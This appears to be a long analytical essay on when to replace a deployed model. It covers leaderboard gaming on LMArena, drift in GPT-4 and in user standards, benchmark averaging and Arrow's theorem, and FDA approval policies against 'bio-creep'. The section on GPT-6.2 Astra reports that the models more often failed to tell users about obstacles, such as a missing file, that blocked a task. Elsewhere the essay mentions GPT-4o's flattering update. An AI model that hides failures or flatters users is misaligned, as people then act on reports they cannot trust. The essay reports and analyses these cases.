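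LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then ranked the released version, which finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that placed it 32nd.

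The votes for the experimental version were genuine, as were the good ratings for OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. But a company that switched to Maverick because it ranked second would have installed a version that had received none of those votes.

### Private tests and unequal data

Meta had been trying out many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million LMArena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories. Providers could test several versions and publish only the best one's score. (Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.)

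Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly attributes the gap to ordinary statistical noise, since the two margins of error overlap. But because of that noise, picking the best of several scores inflates the result. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11. With that error, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

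The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although they report about 100 points for only 10 versions in their summary. LMArena replied that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win only 51.6% of votes against its opponent, compared with 50% if their scores were equal.

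Real differences between versions remain after new votes remove the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on different tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model. That is true for buyers who want what LMArena's voters want, but the provider may have discarded the version that other buyers would find more useful.

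Access to data can have a similar effect. A provider that runs its own model on LMArena sees the requests users send to that model and can train future models on similar ones. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its activity, not 8.8%. These figures hardly conflict, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones, and the two categories add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows.

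Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of LMArena data to see how much the data could help. They tested each copy on the exam questions in MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult LMArena requests for which a language model judges the answers.

| Share of training data from LMArena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
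| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points on the rating scale, while accuracy on the exam questions fell slightly. LMArena replied that a fixed test with an automated judge differs from its own human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with LMArena's, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that human voters would reward this kind of training as much as the judge did. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve at LMArena-style requests without becoming more knowledgeable, but it is not good evidence of how many points a provider would gain.

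A further problem is that voters may never have compared the old and new versions directly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. If the old version stopped appearing before the new one was added, the gap between their ratings comes from indirect comparisons through other models.

That chain is reliable only if the contests test the same things. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at tennis, it doesn't follow that Tom would beat Ronald at tennis. On LMArena, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If an older model was unusually good at Russian, its rating would reflect little of that ability.

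LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a score provisional if the provider had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep that label until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

Leaderboards compare models with different names, but a provider can also change the model behind a name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. GPT-3.5, an older model, became much better at the same task over those three months.

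Many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou say the score fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A model that skips the reasoning may still be able to do it if the user words the request differently.

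A company whose software sends the old instruction gets wrong answers whether the model has lost a capability or only changed its behaviour. The company can fix a change in behaviour by rewriting its instructions, but if the capability is really lost, it has to find another model.

Users may also think a model has declined because they expect more from it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with about 1.26 million LMArena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions never changed. When voters compared the same two models, the share who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs compared often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

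Individual voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain the trend. However, the records identify voters only by network address, so some apparent individuals may be several people. The trend also held after adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of requests, though the researchers could not read the requests.

Preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Comparing satisfaction ratings from different months is therefore risky, and asking the same people to compare two models side by side is safer.

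Rising user standards can make a better version of a model look worse. Suppose users reject 20% of the old version's answers in January and 24% of the new version's in July. If their standards had risen as fast as LMArena voters' did, they would have rejected about 30% of the old version's answers by July, and the new version would be better. A company can avoid misjudging the update by keeping the old version running for some users and comparing ratings of both versions from the same month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a related correction, which estimates the drift in standards from votes on other unchanged models. It cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

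### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 to succeed GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports a 9-point gain on a science benchmark and a 20% lower price per unit of text.

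*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints from some early testers that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave confusing responses and stopped before a task was complete. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. If OpenAI is right, those reviewers, like Maverick's admirers, judged a version that customers would not receive.

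Results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, were also mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most of these tests and fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

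A score for completed tasks can hide this kind of change. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70 | 75 |
| Failed, and told the user | 25 | 15 |
| Failed without telling the user | 5 | 10 |

The candidate completes five more tasks but has twice as many unreported failures. A user who knows that a file is missing can supply it and try again, but one who doesn't may send a client a report based on incomplete figures. If an unreported failure does more harm than a completed task does good, the candidate is worse in this example, even before counting the failures that users could have fixed.

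OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the model in its own software would need to write and test similar instructions.

Similar scores on the other alignment tests are reassuring only about situations like the ones tested. OpenAI cautioned in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

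### Consistency and guessing

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model is right on a single try. But a company whose software sends a model similar questions thousands of times a day also needs to know how consistently the model answers them correctly. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time.

Two versions can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. Suppose the incumbent always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and gets the other 10% wrong, while the candidate has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question. Users can learn which questions to keep away from the incumbent, as the workers did in Bansal and colleagues' game, but they can't learn where the candidate will fail. However, taking the majority of three answers to each question would raise the candidate's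 accuracy to about 97% and leave the incumbent's unchanged. Which version is better depends on whether the company can afford the extra calls.

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess. Accuracy gives no credit for either an admission or a wrong guess, although a wrong guess usually does more harm.

Counting wrong answers separately from declined ones can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose the current model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 43, while a candidate answers 60 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. The candidate gives 5 more correct answers but 22 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but probably not for a pharmacist checking doses.

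The number of wrong answers is not enough by itself either. A model that refused every question would give none.

### What an average of benchmarks assumes

Many leaderboards average the scores from several tests, which counts a point on one test the same as a point on any other. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that a point may be much easier to gain on some tests than on others, so the average rewards progress on the easier ones.

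The spread of models' scores on a test also affects how much that test counts in the average. Suppose model A scores 90% and 60% on two multiple-choice tests, and model B scores 80% and 68%. A leads by 75 to 74 on average. Now suppose someone randomizes half of the first test's answer key. With four options per question, both models would get about a quarter of those questions right, so their scores on that test fall to 57.5% and 52.5%. A is still better on the first test and B on the second, but B now leads by 60.25 to 58.75 on average because A's advantage on the first test has halved.

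A test that becomes too easy can have a similar effect without any tampering. If every leading model scores between 96% and 98%, the test hardly affects the differences between their averages, even if a buyer cares about it more than any other test.

Leaderboards can avoid these problems of scale by using only the order in which each test ranks the models. But a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 about voting applies to this approach. Zhang and Hardt treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. With at least three of each, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

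1. No single test determines the overall ranking.
2. If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models.
4. The method produces a consistent ranking whatever results the tests give.

A common method, which ranks models by how often they beat the others across all tests, breaks the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, to which they then add a fourth, D:

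| Number of tests | Order of A, B and C | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. Adding D brings B to 19 wins, A to 16 and C to 9. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but the rankings imply 16.) B now leads A, although their order is unchanged on every test. The tie broke only because B beats D on all nine tests, while A beats D on six.

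Comparing models two at a time avoids this problem but can lead to a cycle of approvals. In the example, A beats B on six of the nine tests, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. A company that approved any candidate that won on most tests could replace B with A, then A with C, and then C with B, returning to its original model after three approved updates.

Such cycles occur in real data when a leaderboard combines different kinds of measure. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 23 language models on the 57 subjects in MMLU, using accuracy and measures of efficiency such as response time, and found cycles in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen 1.5, Qwen 1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures.

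Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless argue that the fourth condition is too strong, because real measures do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority comparisons cannot form a cycle if the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its highest-ranked point on that line. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or about 41%. A leaderboard's operator can check for the pattern before publishing a ranking.

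Arrow's theorem is also less of an obstacle to approving an update than to ranking a whole market. An update decision compares only the current model and one candidate, so there can be no cycle and no third model to change their order. But the company still has to decide how much each test matters, and averaging the scores with equal weights settles this without considering the company's needs.

Adding more tests does not solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt found across 18 benchmarks that the more a benchmark's tests differed in how they ranked models, the more easily irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. A benchmark made of copies of one test would have a perfectly stable ranking but would measure only one thing.

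### Shortlisting and approval

The votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed covered 129 models, more than any company can test properly. A company that can test only five needs some way of choosing them, and general scores are an easy and reasonable one. Even Singh and colleagues, who are critics of LMArena, said in a 2025 conference presentation that evaluation based on votes from large numbers of users can provide a valuable signal if "done right".

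Large gaps are especially informative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that an average model on LMArena in August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against an average one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 rating points. A buyer who ignored a lead of that size would waste time testing obsolete models. A 20-point lead is a poor reason to prefer one model to another, but using it to draw up a shortlist does little harm, since both models will probably be included.

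A shortlist should include more than the highest-scoring models. Newsroom America reported that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Buyers also differ in what they want from an assistant. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) lists tolerance for errors, desire for explanations and how much independence they want the model to have.

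Mistakes in a shortlist also do fairly little harm. Including an unsuitable model wastes a test, and leaving out a suitable one means missing an improvement. But wrongly approving a replacement exposes every user to its new errors, and general scores reveal very little about those. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that updating from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite improved overall agreement with human judgements, but the newer model misjudged 5.7% of the search results that the older one had judged correctly.

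A company also cannot easily guess where the new errors will be. Sheng and Lu found that, especially on harder tasks, they were not simply on the questions where the old model had been least confident. Providers are unlikely to point them out. According to *Test Before You Deploy*, providers publish release notes but rarely list what has become worse. The company therefore has to run its current model and the shortlisted models on its own requests.

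It is best to do this before the switch, because going back to the old model can introduce more errors than the update did. If an update corrects 500 answers and breaks 200, going back fixes the 200 but breaks the 500, which are new errors for customers who have come to rely on the corrected answers.

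## Approving a long series of updates to medical software

A company that tests every new model against the one it replaces can still end up with a much worse model. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software has an AUC of 0.85, and the manufacturer may release any version whose AUC is at most 0.01 below its predecessor's. If ten versions in a row each lose 0.005, all ten pass, but the last has an AUC of 0.80. It ranks 8,000 of every 10,000 pairs of patients correctly, compared with 8,500 for the original.

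The margin may be sensible for a single update, since a loss of 0.005 could be acceptable if the software needs one fewer blood test. The losses add up because each approved update becomes the baseline for the next. If the manufacturer had to compare every update with the original version, the same margin would allow only the first two. Spotify's guardrails have the same weakness if each experiment compares a change only with the current app.

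Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, in which researchers show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the last one to pass the same kind of test. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the problem for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They think the risk is greater there because software is so easy to change.

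The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed that a manufacturer could agree on rules with the agency in advance, then release updates that met them without further review. The proposal did not specify the rules. Feng and colleagues compared several, and assumed that a manufacturer might propose harmful updates as well as good ones, either because it wanted a simpler model with fewer inputs or because it changed the product mainly to sell it as new and improved.

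### Two measures and a margin

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if, on every measure,

new value ≥ old value − ε,

where ε is the non-inferiority margin for that measure, and if the new value is higher than the old one on at least one measure.

One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 89%. Here are three invented candidates to replace it, with a margin of five points on each measure:

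| Candidate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 87% | Yes |
| B | 95% | 82% | No, specificity falls by seven points |
| C | 86% | 88% | No, neither measure improves |

The rule can reject a beneficial update. If a tenth of scans show a blockage, B finds 8 more blockages and raises 63 more false alarms per 1,000 scans than the current version. A hospital that would accept nine false alarms to find one more blockage should prefer B.

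Requiring an improvement would have stopped the series of updates in the AUC example, because each update would have had to raise the AUC. With two measures, a manufacturer can still raise one while lowering the other. Suppose an update to ContaCT raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, and the next raises specificity by 1.25 points and lowers sensitivity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After ten such updates, sensitivity is 80.75% and specificity is 82.75%.

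### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues treat approval as a long series of statistical tests. At each step the manufacturer proposes a model, and the test uses only data collected after the proposal, so that the model cannot have trained on them. They compared six policies:

- Approve nothing after the original.
- Approve everything.
- Use a fixed baseline, which compares each candidate with the original model. A manufacturer could defend this by arguing that the law only requires its software to be better than care without it.
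- Use a moving baseline, which compares each candidate with the most recently approved model.
- Compare each candidate with every model approved so far, and limit the number of bad approvals.
- Do the same, but allow more bad approvals when the software is improving.

The last two policies also address the risk that a harmful model passes by chance. If each harmful model has a 5% chance of passing a test and the manufacturer proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Repeated attempts therefore make approval easier, unlike extra guardrails within one experiment, which make it harder.

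A bad approval, in Feng and colleagues' definition, is the approval of a model that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. Their first error rate, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time. The simulations used a window of 15 steps and a limit of 0.2. The count-limited policy works like a budget:

1. Give each proposed model a share of the 0.2, which becomes the highest allowed chance of approving it wrongly.
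2. Compare the model with the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and so on. Stop at the first comparison it fails.
3. Repeat the comparisons as new data arrive, until the model passes them all or its waiting time runs out.
4. Return its share to the budget once its test has left the window.

Making more comparisons in the second step does not increase the risk of approving a bad candidate. Such a candidate is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier version, so it can be approved only if it passes that comparison by mistake. The chance of that is no higher than the candidate's share of the budget.

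The drawback is a stricter test. A manufacturer that proposed a model at every step and divided the budget evenly could give each one only about 0.013, while the fixed and moving baselines allow 0.05 every time. Good models therefore need more data to pass. If the window were unlimited, the manufacturer would never recover the budget it had used, and eventually almost nothing would pass.

The second error rate makes allowance for progress:

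bad approval ratio = expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks).

A benchmark is an approved model that is no worse than the previous benchmark on any measure and better on at least one. Each new benchmark adds to the budget. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. A similar limit applies to models wrongly labelled as benchmarks.

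### When the proposals get worse

The simulations used sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five points for each. Feng and colleagues' 2019 preprint gives these averages over 50 runs:

| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise, then swings: updates approved | Rise, then swings: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
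| Approve everything | All | No better than chance | 98 | 71.1% |
| Fixed baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Moving baseline | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| All earlier versions, count limit | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| All earlier versions, ratio limit | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

In the steady decline, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, as in the ContaCT example. Under the moving baseline, sensitivity fell by 7.3 points and specificity by 6.8. Out of every 1,000 people with the disease, the final model missed 73 more than the original did. The fixed baseline and the two stricter policies approved only about one update, because a second would have left both measures below the original model's.

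This scenario was designed to produce creep, and it ran for 200 steps. If a manufacturer proposed one model a month, 200 steps would take nearly 17 years, although software firms can move much faster.

In the other scenario, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. The fixed baseline did badly because, once the software had improved by about ten points, a much worse model could still pass a comparison with the original. The moving baseline and the two stricter policies all held candidates to the improved standard, and the moving baseline did slightly better because its tests were easier to pass. A manufacturer cannot know in advance which pattern its updates will follow, and comparing with all earlier versions came close to the best result in both scenarios.

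### What caution costs

Two further scenarios measured how much each policy slowed good updates. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. In the other, each proposal was about four points better than the current model on both measures. The average columns show sensitivity over the whole run.

| Policy | More data: average | More data: final | Large improvements: average | Large improvements: final |
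|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 57.4% | 57.4% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | 92.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Fixed baseline | 84.5% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Moving baseline | 84.0% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| All earlier versions, count limit | 82.5% | 95.2% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| All earlier versions, ratio limit | 82.5% | 95.4% | 75.7% | 80.2% |

(The published paper says that the final models under the ratio limit and the moving baseline differed by 4% in the last scenario, but the preprint's table gives 80.2% for both.)

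The stricter policies mostly delayed improvements. A policy that did not approve a model with a small gain could approve a later one with a bigger gain, so every policy that allowed updates ended at nearly the same sensitivity. The delay still led to more missed cases among patients assessed in the meantime. In the scenario with growing data, the count limit led to about 15 more missed cases per 1,000 people with the disease than the moving baseline did, and about 97 more than approving everything. Refusing all updates was far worse than any other policy.

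The ratio limit was meant to reward progress, but it helped little. When the data grew, improvements were usually too small to produce new benchmarks, so the budget rarely increased. When improvements were large, average sensitivity was only 0.4 points higher under the ratio limit than under the count limit.

Protection against creep is not obviously worthwhile. Compared with the moving baseline, the count limit raised average sensitivity by 2.3 points in the steady decline but lowered it by 1.5 and 1.8 points in the two improving scenarios. On those averages alone, a manufacturer would need to think a steady decline about 40% likely before choosing the count limit. But the loss from creep keeps growing, and had reached 6.3 points by the end of the run, while the loss from a delay ends when the better model is approved.

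A long series of updates also requires a lot of fresh test data. The simulation of steady decline used 200 new cases in the first step and increased that number by ten at each later step, for a total of 239,000. Someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis for each case.

### Changing patients and changing practice

These results assume that the better of two models stays better. Feng and colleagues simulated models whose performance rose and fell over time, with every proposal worse on average than the current model. When the proposals and the current model rose and fell together, the policy with the count limit approved a bad update in about one run in fifty. When they rose and fell at opposite times, the proposals sometimes looked better, and the policy approved an average of 0.8 updates per run. Average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without any updates. Feng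 and colleagues recommend tracking all the proposed models to check that their ranking is stable before relying on such a policy.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error limits hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and it studies approval policies for populations that change.

Predictions can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. If a doctor treats a patient whom the software flags, the predicted illness may never occur, as with the statins in the heart-risk data. Feng and colleagues considered only software whose predictions do not affect the outcome.

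Two discussions of the study in the same issue of the journal, by Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) and by Rose (2021), raised difficulties that arise in real use. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), Feng and colleagues agreed that their work needed "substantial extensions" to establish whether and how anyone could use such policies safely. They also noted that seemingly harmless policies had allowed creep even with stable, representative data. The criticism is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on their solutions than to doubt their warning.

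Pennello and his three co-authors work at the FDA, and all four have collaborated with Feng on a project described in the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The project began in December 2020 and addresses two of the practical problems. One is how to approve updates that keep a model accurate as medical practice changes. The other is how to test many updates on the same benchmark data, since collecting a new set for every minor change may be impractical.

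Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA now lets manufacturers agree on future updates with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, updates that follow the plan do not need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

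The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts, as did the FDA's December 2024 guidance of the same title, which describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from each. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
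- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer must define in advance.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its model on data from more patients of the same kind, or to adapt it to images from a new scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

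The manufacturer proposes the performance measures and acceptance criteria, and the FDA judges whether they suit the device. The plan must link each planned change to a specific test. The manufacturer should justify using different criteria from those for the original device, or only some of the original tests. Agreeing on the measures in advance prevents a manufacturer from choosing a favourable one after seeing the results, but the plan still depends on the two sides choosing good measures.

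The 2024 guidance also asks manufacturers to consider the populations that will use the device, including race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age where relevant. The tests should support safety and effectiveness across all of these populations, and a single average would be weak evidence of this. Feng and colleagues note that a policy can treat each subgroup's performance as a separate measure. That would protect small groups, but the manufacturer would need enough cases from each group to test it reliably.

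If an update fails to meet its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application. Releasing it without one can make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order. The manufacturer can always choose not to make a planned change.

### Baselines under the plan

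Whether a plan prevents creep depends partly on how the manufacturer words the acceptance criteria. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 87%. Requiring every update to reach at least 85% on comparable patients sets a fixed floor, but it would allow the software to improve to 92% and then fall back to 85%. If the rule is instead that no update may lose more than two percentage points against the current version, sensitivity could fall to 85%, then 83%, then 81% over three updates. Requiring each update to come within two points of the best version so far would avoid both problems, but it would rule out some worthwhile trade-offs between measures.

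American law adds a check at the next formal review for devices that use the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan. In the example, the manufacturer must use the 87% version for comparison, even if the older device's sensitivity has since fallen to 81%.

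This baseline can also move. Once the FDA clears a later application that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as the comparison for future ones. Losses could still build up from one clearance to the next, though FDA staff would have a chance to notice them each time.

The check is weaker than the full expert review that Feng and colleagues suggested. When a manufacturer applies for a further change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan and needs to understand how the device now performs. But if those updates followed the plan, it does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. A weak acceptance criterion could therefore affect several updates before anyone outside the company examined their combined effect. A formal review happens only if the manufacturer needs a new authorisation.

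Outsiders may also find it hard to judge a plan. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance an update must achieve, but manufacturers may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The label should tell users that updates may change the device's performance, and the manufacturer should revise the label when they do. A revised label would help a doctor who has learned when to trust the old version, provided it describes where the new version is weaker as well as its overall performance.

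The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the date from which its rules would apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year.

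## What evidence would justify replacing a deployed model

The eight cases used different aggregate metrics, which failed to detect different problems. The table pairs each case with a test that could have exposed the problem before release.

| Case | Aggregate used | What it missed | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage credit scores | Gini; share of defaults in the riskiest tenth | The same score meant a different risk, and lenders could pick the higher one | Default rates by score band; fees if lenders always pick the better score |
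| Heart risk equations | C-statistic | Predicted risks fell by about half | Number of people who cross the treatment threshold |
| Machine learning in credit | AUC | A wider racial gap in interest rates | Simulated approvals and rates by group |
| Retrained classifiers | Accuracy | New errors on cases that people trusted | Flips on the same cases |
| Bing's bug | Queries and revenue per user | Bad search results | Side-by-side ratings of the results |
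| GPT-4o | User ratings and return visits | Flattery | Both versions' replies to bad ideas |
| Leaderboards | Votes or average scores | Performance on a buyer's own work | Both models on the buyer's own requests |
| Series of medical updates | Comparison with the last version | Small losses that add up | Comparison with all earlier versions |

All of these tests use stored cases or sample requests, so a team could run them before any customer uses the candidate model. But before approving an update, the team doesn't know which of these problems the update has, so it needs a set of tests that would catch most of them with reasonable effort.

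The evidence needed to justify replacing a deployed model depends on how soon a mistake would show and whether anyone could undo it. ChatGPT's users complained about the flattering update at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. A mortgage lender may wait years to see defaults, and cannot take back the loans. A doctor who restarts a statin at the next appointment cannot undo a heart attack that the drug would have prevented. Errors in diagnostic software are quick to find in a test, because an expert can read the same scan the same day, but a patient with a missed blockage may never recover. Monitoring after release can replace some testing for a chatbot or a search engine, at least for faults that users notice and dislike, but it is a poor substitute for testing in lending and medicine.

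### The same recent cases for both models

The easiest useful test is to run both models on the same recent cases and count the decisions that would change. This test doesn't require outcome data, so Diao and colleagues could show that 14.3 million people would lose a statin recommendation without waiting to see who had a heart attack.

Banks have long used a similar comparison for another purpose. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examination manual that dates from 2007, describes lenders that use two credit scores at once. Some applicants pass both cut-offs, some fail both, and some pass only one. When a lender replaces one score with another, the decision would change for the applicants who pass only one. The lender can count and identify them in an afternoon, but it will take years to learn whether they repay.

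The test should use cases more recent than either model's training data and apply the same definition of success to both models. Workshop slides from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2006), which supervises national banks, list differences in time horizon and in the definition of a bad loan among the things to understand before comparing models. A score built to predict trouble within two years may look worse than it is when tested on defaults over ten years.

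When the test needs correct answers, comparing both models on the same cases saves a lot of work. If the outputs are yes or no, the models can differ in accuracy only because of the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 7% of 10,000 scans, a radiologist has to review only those 700, preferably without knowing which model gave which answer. This gives the change in accuracy but not the accuracy of either model, and it cannot find errors that both models make.

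### Calibration at the thresholds in use

If people act on the predicted risks themselves, a team also has to check that the candidate's predictions are accurate at the risk levels where decisions change. Van Calster and colleagues give an example of an update that two popular aggregate metrics would have misjudged. Their ovarian tumour model, ADNEX, underestimated risk in a group of 894 women, where the number with cancer was 23% higher than it predicted. They recalibrated the model with a simple formula that kept the women in the same order of risk.

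Recalibrating the model did not change its AUC. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell, because the recalibrated model would send more women with benign tumours for extensive surgery. But the Brier score improved, as did every other measure that is best only when the predictions equal the true risks. A committee that looked only at AUC would have seen no reason to approve the update, and one that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

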